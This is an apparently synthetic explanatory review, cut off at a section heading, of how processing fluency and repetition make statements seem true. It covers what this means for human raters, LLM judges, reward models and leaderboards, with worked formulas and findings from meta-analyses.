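# Processing fluency as a false sign of truth for human raters and model judges

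## Processing fluency, perplexity and the use of ratings

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person understands a piece of information. People treat that ease as evidence about the information itself, so a statement that is easy to read tends to seem truer, as does one they have seen before (the illusory truth effect). This is relevant to language models because developers train and rank them partly on judgments of which of two answers is better. Some of those judgments come from people and others from language models, which, according to several studies, favour text that is easy for them to predict. If ease can influence these judgments, a smoothly worded false answer may be rated above an awkwardly worded true one.

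One answer to the question of whether lightning can strike the same place twice is "No. Lightning never strikes the same place twice." Another is "It can, since to structures of considerable height, isolated ones particularly, repeated strikes occur, upward of twenty annually in certain instances." The second answer is true, though it reads less smoothly than the first, which repeats a false proverb. The US National Weather Service's *Lightning Myths and Facts* lists the proverb as a myth and gives the Empire State Building an average of 23 strikes a year.

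### What makes a statement easy to process

The psychologist Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, sorts the sources of fluency by the stage of reading or listening at which they act. Some affect how quickly a person makes out the words, such as print contrast, font, handwriting, a speaker's accent, and how long the text stays in view. Others affect how quickly a person grasps the meaning, such as the complexity of the message, its fit with the context, and what the person already knows. Repetition helps at both stages. If the two lightning answers are set in the same font, they are equally legible, but the proverb is still easier to process because most readers have heard it many times, its words are short and plain, and it agrees with what they half remember.

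Schwarz concludes that people are very sensitive to how easy or difficult something feels to process, but much less sensitive to the cause. A text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument is incoherent, and only the incoherence is a fault in the text. A rater who struggles through the awkward true answer could therefore attribute the difficulty to a weak argument.

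Preferring easy text can be reasonable. Coherent statements that agree with other things a person knows are also easier to process, so ease carries some information about truth. Clarity also makes an answer better, and raters asked which answer is more helpful should be expected to reward it. The problem arises when people treat a rating that partly reflects clarity as a judgment of truth.

Fluency often occurs alongside confidence, length, formatting and persuasiveness, which can also win votes. Confidence is how sure the writer sounds. "Lightning may well strike twice" is hedged but easy to read, while a page of jargon can be confident and hard to read. Length is also distinct from fluency, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls the preference for longer answers verbosity bias. Formatting, such as headings, lists and bold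 type, overlaps with fluency because it can make a page easier to scan, but it can also suggest effort or thoroughness without making any sentence easier to read. Persuasiveness is a text's effect on belief, which can come from evidence, authority or emotion as well as from ease of reading.

These are hard to separate because they tend to appear in the same answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives "verbose, confident-sounding responses" as a typical product of training too hard on ratings, and lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases to watch for when collecting ratings. In the lightning pair, the smooth false answer is also shorter and blunter, so a single vote for it can't show whether the rater liked its smoothness, its brevity or its flat "No".

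### Perplexity

Predictability is a language model's nearest counterpart to ease of processing. A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", for which "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not.

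Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appears, p₂ the probability of the next one given everything before it, and so on through all n tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the four tokens of a short answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their negative logs are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.04, or about 2.8. If the four tokens of another answer have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the average negative log is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if there had been ten equally likely tokens at every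 step.

Because the formula averages over tokens, a long answer does not get a higher perplexity just for being long. A single surprising token can still raise the perplexity of a short answer considerably. Changing one of the 0.5s in the easier answer to 0.005 raises its perplexity from 2.8 to about 8.9. Correct answers sometimes depend on such a token, an unexpected name or figure where the familiar one would have been wrong.

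Perplexity depends on the model and the context. A different model will give the same sentence a different perplexity, and so will the same model if the question comes before the sentence. The formula has no term for truth. A model whose training text contains the lightning proverb thousands of times is likely to give "twice" a probability close to 1 after "Lightning never strikes the same place", because those words so often occur together.

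Low perplexity is at best a rough proxy for processing fluency in human readers. Repetition and common wording tend to lower perplexity and make text easier to read. But a faint grey font slows a human reader without changing perplexity, and the standard clauses of a software licence can be highly predictable to a model yet hard for a person to read.

### From a comparison to a training signal

Training usually begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to adjust such a model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first teach the model to respond to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the score an answer would receive. Finally, they have the language model write new answers,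 score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 example answers for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the last step.

A human rater typically sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference on a scale, for instance from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers then commonly keep only the direction of the preference. If a rater slightly prefers a false answer because it reads smoothly, that preference is recorded the same way as a confident choice based on the facts. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

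A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers in place of a person, a practice that Zheng and colleagues call "LLM-as-a-judge". They distinguish three set-ups, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. Only the reference solution gives the judge something outside the answers to check them against. Model judges are appealing largely because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at about a dollar or more and one from a model judge at under a cent.

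A model judge's verdicts depend partly on its instructions. The pairwise comparison prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote, which was widely used in later work, lists accuracy as one of six criteria, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. It includes warnings against being swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants, but none about smooth or familiar wording.

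To learn from a pile of such verdicts, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Give answer A the score a and answer B the score b; then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a probability of about 73 per cent, and one that scores 2 points higher has about 88 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

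A reward model is usually a language model refitted to output a single score instead of the next token. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a rater has picked one. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the negative log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model currently scores the awkward true answer 1 and the smooth false answer 0, and the rater picked the smooth one. The model gave that choice a probability of 27 per cent, so the loss is 1.31. If the scores had been reversed, the loss would have been 0.31. Training therefore raises the smooth answer's score and lowers the awkward answer's, whatever the rater's reason for the choice.

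The training procedure gives the reward model no information about why a rater preferred an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, explains that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater, human or machine, was using on the examples at hand. If ease of reading consistently sways raters, the score will partly track ease of reading, and the reward model will apply that preference to answers no rater has seen. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but a consistent bias stays in the average.

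In the last step of RLHF, the pursuit of reward has a brake on it. Left to itself, the optimisation can carry the language model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the version that had just learned to answer questions. The model then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Lambert shows that under the ideal trade-off, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

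Suppose the starting model produces the two lightning answers equally often, the reward model scores the smooth false one one point higher, and β is 0.5. The ideal result would then produce the smooth false answer about 7.4 times as often as the awkward true one. If the reward model scored both the same, the odds would stay even.

The drift penalty also favours predictable text, regardless of the ratings. If the starting model wrote the proverb ten times as often as the awkward but true answer, then at the same β the true answer would need a reward about 1.15 points higher to become equally likely.

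### Leaderboards and benchmarks

The same kinds of verdict also determine how models rank. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a user puts a question of their choice to two anonymous models, votes for the better response, and only then learns the models' names. The user does not need to know the right answer. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside the Arena, can use a model judge instead, as do later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn the resulting wins and losses into a ranking by scoring each model instead of each answer. If graders preferred smooth text, models that write smoothly would rank higher, even if nobody trained on the verdicts.

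Some training and testing does not use ratings. When a program can check the result, as with many mathematics problems and coding tasks, developers can reward correct answers directly. Ratings matter most for explanations, advice, summaries, and factual answers that nobody has the time or means to verify.

### The question in exact form

The Bradley–Terry formula can express how ease of processing might distort a grader's verdicts. Suppose two answers are alike in length, tone and formatting, and the grader gives c points for being correct and f points for being easier to process. An awkward true answer then leads a smooth false one by c − f points. If c is 1.5 and f is zero, the true answer wins 82 per cent of the time. If f rises to 0.5, it wins 73 per cent of the time, so ease has spoiled about one verdict in eleven without changing which answer wins overall. If f is 2, the true answer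 wins only 38 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among many such graders would choose the false one.

Both numbers can vary by grader and by kind of question. A meteorologist would presumably have a very large c for lightning and perhaps a small one for medieval law. For any grader, human or model, there are two things to find out. The first is whether ease changes the verdict between two equally correct answers, such as the awkward true answer and "Yes. Lightning often strikes the same place twice". If it does, f is above zero. The second is whether ease can outweigh the difference in correctness when one answer is true and the other is false. If it can, f exceeds c.

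## The effect of fluency on human judgments of truth

Most of what psychologists know about fluency and truth comes from experiments on repetition, since repeating a statement makes it easier to process without changing its wording. In the exposure phase of a typical experiment, participants go through a list of statements, often while doing something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. A few minutes to several weeks later, they see a second list that mixes some of the old statements with new ones, and they judge how true each statement is, either on a scale (often six points) or by choosing "true" or "false". Researchers usually make the statements that are old for some participants new for others, so differences in content can't explain a higher average rating for the old ones.

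The statements are mostly trivia that few people could know. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, used statements such as "The latest eruption of Láscar volcano was on 18th April 2006", and kept only those that 40 to 60 per cent of people in a pretest had called true. Knowledge contributes almost nothing to judgments of such statements, which makes a bias easy to detect but leaves open whether the bias could outweigh knowledge.

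Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, ran the first experiment of this kind. Participants rated the truth of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, and did not change for the others.

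Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that researchers have since found the effect in advertising, political opinions, rumours, health claims and stereotypes. They add that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments, so asking raters whether familiarity swayed them is a poor check. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Illusory truth effect*, researchers in 2020 tested up to 27 repetitions and found that perceived truth rose most at the second encounter and little after that.

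### The size of the repetition effect

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, express the effect as a standardised difference. The usual measures are Cohen's d and Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ (average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new statements) / standard deviation

The standard deviation usually measures the spread among participants' average ratings. If that spread is 0.6 points on a six-point scale, a g of 0.37 means that repetition raises ratings by about 0.2 points. It also means that one person's average for repeated statements would be higher than another person's average for new ones about 60 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if g were zero.

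In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of repetition's effect on judged truth, covering 51 studies. They measured the effect in two ways. The within-items measure, the rise in a statement's rating from its first showing to its second, averaged 0.39. The between-items measure, which compares repeated statements with new ones in the same session, averaged 0.50. Most later work uses the between-items measure.

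Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated g at 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Small studies with unimpressive results often go unpublished, which inflates the published average, so Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what the effect would be in a very large study. Before the correction, their estimate was 0.57, according to their supplement, which is slightly above the 2010 estimate of 0.50, so the drop to 0.37 does not mean that the effect has weakened. The uncorrected figure also depended on how they filled in statistics that many papers had left out, and different assumptions gave anything from 0.46 to 0.65.

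The true effect also varies widely between experimental conditions. The variances in the supplement imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 before the correction, nearly as large as the uncorrected average. A rating project therefore can't assume that the effect on its own raters is 0.37.

Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, collected the individual responses behind many of these studies. An analysis on the database's website gives a much larger g of 0.70, but it includes only studies with shared raw data, which are not a random sample. In the individual responses, repetition moved judgments on rating scales by 0.08 of the scale's range, a little under half a point out of six. Where participants chose between "true" and "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.79, which in TED means a rise from about 50 to about 65 per cent.

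People differed widely in these data. If the differences follow the bell curve that the analysis assumes, about one person in five would show no effect or a reversed one. Recruiting those people as raters may not help much, because a person's score on one occasion predicts very little about their score on the next, so much of their apparent immunity may be noise.

The odds ratio of 1.79 is a shift of 0.58 on the log-odds scale, the same kind of scale the Bradley–Terry formula uses for f. But the figure isn't a valid estimate of f for a rater choosing between two answers, because these participants judged single statements, most of which they knew nothing about.

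### When the effect grows or shrinks

The journal published a *Peer Review File* with the meta-analysis, containing the reviewers' criticisms and the replies. A revised draft quoted there has these corrected estimates for different kinds of study:

| Condition | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 309 | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 43 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
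| Opinions and marketing claims | 12 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| Participants judged truth at first exposure | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Participants did an unrelated task at first exposure | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Participants only read or listened at first exposure | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Exact repetition | 350 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Test straight after exposure | 135 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
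| Test more than a week later | 41 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

How much repetition makes a statement seem true depends heavily on what people do when they first see it. If they judge its truth then, later repetition adds almost nothing to its perceived truth for a while. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which this protection had disappeared after two days. The effect of repetition is larger when people see the statement for longer the first time, but the time allowed for the final judgment makes no clear difference. Labels or feedback about a statement's truth at first exposure also change the effect.

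The estimate for headlines is probably low because of what readers already knew. Researchers choose trivia statements to be ambiguous, but in many headline studies they did not select for ambiguity, and Ye and colleagues suggest that readers could often recognise the false headlines. The effect did not differ reliably between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33).

The evidence on delay is less clear. The estimates in the table fall with time, but the differences were not consistent once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. Comparing different studies is also a weak test of delay, because they differ in many other ways. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) varied the delay within a single study and found that the effect shrank as the delay increased.

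In nearly all these experiments, each participant judges repeated and new statements together, which is called a mixed design. Earlier work had found a smaller effect when people judge only repeated statements or only new ones, and the reviewers' most consequential objection was that the first draft did not separate the two designs. When the team separated them, only 5 of the 366 effect sizes came from unmixed designs. Those 5 averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, compared with 0.38 for mixed designs. Five results are too few to show whether the designs differ, but people may respond more to how easy a statement is to process compared with the others in the list than to how easy it is in itself.

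If that is right, the format of a rating task matters. The contrast in fluency is clearer when a rater sees a smooth answer beside an awkward one than when they score one answer at a time from a model that always writes smoothly. Developers mostly train reward models on side-by-side comparisons.

### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of having encountered it. To show that ease itself raises truth ratings, researchers have to make new statements easier or harder to process.

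Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, used colour to vary how easy statements were to see. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students called the clearly visible statements true more often, but the effect was small (d of about 0.13). In the comparison used above for g, the clearer statements would come out ahead about 54 per cent of the time.

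Scholl and colleagues recount that people also rated statements as truer when related words had prepared them for the content, even though the statements were not repeated. In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported that colour contrast affected judgments of truth when it broke a pattern, as when an easy-to-read statement followed several hard-to-read ones. They proposed that people notice ease mainly when they do not expect it, which would also explain the advantage of mixed lists.

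In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce that result in two online studies. They varied how many statements in a row had high or low contrast, and in one condition had participants calibrate the colours beforehand. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected switch in it affected truth judgments. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the null result was not due to the colours making no difference to reading. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

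Studies that vary wording are closer to the task of rating model answers. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people found statements truer when the wording was concrete enough to picture than when it was abstract. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, published a plan for repeating the experiment before they ran it. They found no effect as large as the smallest one they had decided would be of interest.

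These results leave the repetition effect intact but weaken the usual explanation of it. If ease in general made statements seem true, easier print should have done so in Aktepe and Heck's studies, where it was shown to make reading easier. The manipulations may have been too weak. The meta-analysis raised this problem with the older studies, noting that a fair comparison of colour with repetition requires both to feel equally easy, which no study had ensured. Saving two seconds on a familiar idea may also feel different from saving a fraction of a second on a clear font. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the ease explanation harder to test, since any null result could be blamed on a weak manipulation.

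The distinction between familiar content and smooth style matters for raters. People have heard "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" many times, and there is strong evidence that repetition makes a statement seem more true. If a model writes an unfamiliar falsehood in clear prose, the concrete-wording replication gives little reason to expect that the prose alone would make it seem true. However, neither experiment directly tested two competing answers.

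### Explanations of the effect

According to the fluency account, people notice that a statement is easy to process and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. If so, the effect should weaken when people can see where the ease comes from. Scholl and colleagues describe experiments on related judgments that support this prediction. In these experiments, people stopped relying on how easily memories came to mind once they attributed the ease to something irrelevant.

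A simpler possible explanation is that people may remember having seen the statement and reason that it must have come from somewhere. This fits the failures to find an effect of colour or wording, because neither gives the reader anything to recognise. People can also be wrong about why they recognise a statement. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2024) reports four experiments with 773 participants, who were asked whether they had known each trivia statement before the experiment began. Repetition made them more likely to believe that they had. A rater in that position would feel that they were drawing on their own knowledge.

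According to the referential theory, understanding a statement links its parts in memory, such as lightning, a place and a second strike. When people see the statement again, those parts fit together more easily, and this coherence makes it seem true. If so, a paraphrase of a statement people have already seen should also seem truer, because it keeps the links and changes only the words. The table's estimate of 0.63 for paraphrases is consistent with this, but it is based on only 16 effect sizes, and Dechêne and colleagues had estimated just 0.22, from six.

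A draft of the new meta-analysis used the effect of early truth judgments as evidence against the referential theory. According to the draft, judging truth requires thought, so it should strengthen the links and enlarge the truth effect, yet it nearly removes it. One reviewer disputed both steps, arguing that judging a statement's truth is not the same as processing it deeply, and that people may simply recall their earlier judgment later.

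Easy processing may feel pleasant, and people may take that feeling as evidence that a statement is true. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of facial muscles while people met repeated and new statements. Repetition relaxed the muscle that draws the brows together and the one that wrinkles the forehead, and people were then more likely to judge the statement true. Both the muscle response and the truth effect were weaker after a longer interval. The researchers interpret the relaxation as a sign of positive feeling, reduced effort and familiarity together, so it can't show which of these influences the judgment.

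These explanations are compatible, and most experiments change several of the proposed causes at once. Testing people after a delay also does little to separate them, because ease, recognition and links in memory should all fade with time.

### Stages of the decision

Response times offer another way in. A diffusion model treats a true-or-false decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally moves up and down until it reaches an upper limit, at which the person answers "true", or a lower one, at which they answer "false". By fitting the model to both the answers and the time they took, researchers can estimate three things separately:

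- The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which evidence pushes the tally.
- The response bias is where the tally starts. With evidence perfectly balanced, a tally that starts 60 per cent of the way from "false" to "true" will end at "true" 60 per cent of the time.
- The nondecision time covers everything outside the weighing of evidence, such as making out the words and pressing the key.

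Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, applied the model in two experiments. In the first, 75 people judged repeated and new statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition made evidence accumulate faster towards "true", started the tally nearer to "true", and shortened the nondecision time. All three effects were weaker after a week.

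In the second experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer, so the researchers could time the reading separately. People read repeated questions faster. When the analysis covered only the time spent on the answer, the bias towards "true" remained but the drift rate no longer changed. When it included the reading time, the change in drift rate reappeared. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may begin to gather evidence while still reading the question.

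In a diffusion model, nondecision time affects how long a response takes but not which answer is chosen. This fits what Aktepe and Heck found with colour, where people read faster without believing more. Repetition changes the judgment through bias and drift, and either could arise from easier comprehension, recognition or links in memory. Two experiments with fewer than 160 people in total are also limited evidence for dividing a decision into stages, particularly when one result depends on when timing starts.

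In three experiments reported in *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that time pressure did not increase the truth effect. They had expected an increase, on the view that people can judge by fluency quickly but need time and care to use their knowledge.

### Whether knowledge protects against the effect

A rating project has little control over which proverbs its raters have heard, but it can hire raters who know the subject. How much this would help depends on whether people consult their knowledge before they rely on how easily they process a claim, or after.

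In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) compared how repetition affected truth ratings for statements that participants knew to be true or false and for statements they were unsure about. In one experiment, they assessed this knowledge using both general norms for what people know and a test of each participant. Repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what a participant knew. The researchers called this knowledge neglect, meaning that people fail to use what they know when a statement is easy to process.

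They also proposed two models of the order of events, which Schmidt and Heck (2024) later analysed in a preprint. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when they have neither to go on. If knowledge comes first, fluency acts only when retrieval fails. If fluency comes first, knowledge gets a chance only when the person does not rely on ease. The probability of calling a false statement "true" is then

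knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In an example with invented numbers, a rater retrieves the relevant fact 80 per cent of the time and guesses evenly otherwise, and F is zero for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. Both models predict that the rater will accept 10 per cent of new falsehoods. With repeated falsehoods, the rater accepts 12 per cent if knowledge comes first and 28 per cent if fluency does. The models make identical predictions for true statements, with acceptance rising from 90 to 92 per cent in this example, so researchers can distinguish between the models only by testing false statements.

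The models also differ in how repetition affects a rater's ability to tell true statements from false ones. If knowledge comes first, the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false statements is K, so repetition does not change it and only makes the rater say "true" more often. If fluency comes first, the gap is K × (1 − F), which repetition reduces from 80 to 64 percentage points in the example. Schmidt and Heck examined these predictions formally and stressed that comparing the models depends on auxiliary assumptions.

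From their second experiment, Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when knowledge is available, which supports the fluency-first order. However, they and others had measured knowledge after participants read the statements, and reading a falsehood can change a person's answer to a later question about it. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods*, therefore measured knowledge beforehand and still found that repetition made known falsehoods seem truer.

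*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since returned to the model in which fluency dominates. Repetition can increase belief in known falsehoods even if fluency does not come first, because a person who passes a knowledge check may still fail to retrieve the fact when judging the statement. In the example, even the knowledge-first rater accepts slightly more falsehoods after repetition, 12 per cent instead of 10. The two orders differ in the size of the increase, and estimates of that size depend on how well the researchers have measured K and on the assumptions that Schmidt and Heck point out. The 2020 result therefore shows that knowing the fact does not protect people completely, but it does not establish how much protection they have.

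For a project hiring experts, this difference matters a lot in practice. If knowledge comes first, a meteorologist who reliably recalls that lightning strikes tall buildings repeatedly would almost never be misled by the proverb. If fluency comes first, the same meteorologist would still accept it whenever they relied on its familiarity. For raters who know nothing about the subject, K is zero and the two formulas are the same. With the numbers above, repetition raises these raters' acceptance of a falsehood from 50 to 60 per cent.

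## When fluency is a valid sign of truth

For a rater who knows nothing about a subject, relying on ease might be better than guessing at random. The experiments on repetition can't settle this, because researchers usually make half of the repeated statements true and half false. The proportions may be different in ordinary life. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that most statements people encounter are true, so people are justified in treating ease as a sign of truth.

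They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it yields true beliefs often enough. Reber and Unkelbach set the threshold at better than chance, meaning that more than half of the judgments are right. They then apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

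Here P(fluent | true) is the probability that a true statement is easy to process, and P(true) is the share of statements that are true. Reber and Unkelbach count only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes false statements as easy to process as true ones. The two fluency terms then cancel, so P(true | fluent) equals P(true). If 90 per cent of the statements a person has encountered are true, then 90 per cent of the easy ones are true as well.

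People do not always use fluency as a cue. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach draw on, 71 students called about 60 per cent of repeated statements true. If 90 per cent of the statements were true, someone who answered this way would be right 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which passes the test.

This result is weaker than it looks, because once the fluency terms cancel, ease doesn't help a person tell the true statements they have met from the false ones. The 90 per cent comes entirely from the base rate, and a person who believed everything they had met before, easy or not, would be right just as often. When a rater compares two answers of which exactly one is true, the base rate is a half, and ease helps only if true answers tend to be easier to process than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach think they are, and the case for relying on ease in rating depends on this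 premise.

### Testing the premises

The claim that most statements people encounter are true rests partly on a norm of conversation, that speakers generally try to say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions. They also cite a study that found errors in under 2 per cent of the cancer information on both Wikipedia and a professional database. Encyclopedias are written with unusual care, though, and Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how much of what people encounter is true.

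A rating task may be another exception. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that being told something is a reason to believe it, but reading it in a true-or-false quiz is not, because a quiz item is as likely to be false as true. Two conflicting answers shown to a rater are more like quiz items than like things the rater has been told.

A better reason to think true statements are easier to process is that people should encounter them more often than any particular false alternative. The Great Pyramid, for example, has one true height and any number of false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any one wrong figure. Reber and Unkelbach add the condition that no specific falsehood has become established. The argument therefore fails for established falsehoods such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice."

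Whether ease is informative also depends on the question, because how often people hear about something doesn't always match how common or large it is. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study in which stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but news coverage made homicide far more familiar. Familiarity is a better guide to city size, since newspapers write more about large cities. In four experiments, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008, *Fluency Heuristic*) found that the ease of retrieving something from memory can serve as a proxy for real-world quantities.

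Reber and Unkelbach also argue that fluency can signal truth because true statements must be consistent with each other, and people process coherent material more easily. But a statement can also cohere with a falsehood. Mikell and Powell gave people a quiz containing false claims, such as that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Afterwards, participants gave somewhat lower ratings to true statements that the false claims contradicted, such as that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

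These arguments don't apply to style. Reber and Unkelbach report that people find aphorisms more convincing when they rhyme. For example, "Birds of a feather flock together" seems truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Rhyme makes a saying easier to process, but neither repetition nor coherence is a reason to expect rhyming sayings to be true more often.

### Evidence that people learn the cue

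If people trust fluency because easy-to-process statements have usually been true in their experience, they should trust it less when that changes. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this by giving people feedback on easy true-or-false questions. In one condition, every true statement appeared in faint colours and every false one in clear colours. When participants then judged statements whose truth they did not know, they called the faint ones true more often. In another experiment, participants learned the same link from colour, then judged repeated and new statements in ordinary print. They called the new ones true more often, as if they had learned to distrust fluency in general.

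Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that feedback reversed the effect of clear colours on truth judgements but not the effect of repetition. In their first experiment, 45 students received feedback on 60 easy statements. For some students, all the false statements were in clear colours, and for the others, all the false statements were ones they had read earlier. The colour group later called 51 per cent of faint statements true, against 46 per cent of clear ones. The repetition group still called 62 per cent of repeated statements true, against 54 per cent of new ones.

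The second experiment trained students with colour only, then varied both colour and repetition in the test. The 21 students who had learned that clear print meant "false" applied this to colour, calling 69 per cent of faint statements true and 62 per cent of clear ones. But they still called 74 per cent of repeated statements true, compared with 57 per cent of new ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that the reversal spread to repetition in Unkelbach's study because only repetition varied in his test, which made fluency from repetition easy to confuse with fluency from colour.

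These groups were small, and 60 statements are few compared with a lifetime of experience with repetition. However, a larger study, *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), supports the distinction between the two kinds of ease. Repeating a statement's content affected judgments of truth more than visual contrast did, while contrast had the larger effect on judgments of beauty. A rater who has learned to distrust slick presentation may therefore still trust familiar claims.

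People adjust to how reliable their surroundings are. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people a feed of 16 news headlines, either 12 or 4 of them true. In both conditions, half of the headlines repeated later were true, so only the rest of the feed differed. Repetition raised belief much less after the mostly false feed. According to the preprint, most participants in that condition did not show the illusory truth effect, and some believed headlines less after seeing them repeated. So some people can come to distrust repetition, although the students Silva and colleagues trained to do so did not as a group. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a similar adjustment, with people making more errors, and making them faster, on whichever type of headline was rarer in their feed.

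Repetition can even make a statement seem more likely to be fake. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) first reported this, but programming errors in the experiments made the result uncertain. *Robustness Tests Replicate Corneille et al.'s (2020) Fake News by Repetition Effect* (Béna, Corneille and colleagues, 2022) corrected the errors and reran two of the experiments with 540 people. In one, 160 participants judged whether statements had been used as fake news on social media. They answered yes for 53 per cent of repeated statements and 43 per cent of new ones. When the question did not mention social media, repetition made statements seem truer instead.

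Béna and colleagues take this to mean that people interpret ease of processing according to the setting, and that on social media they expect what spreads to be false. This fits Schwarz's view that what people infer from ease depends on which everyday theory about the mind the task makes them think of. But the experiment's question combined whether a statement was false with whether it had circulated. Someone who recognises a statement has a reason to think it has circulated, whatever they believe about its truth.

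### Ease follows belief

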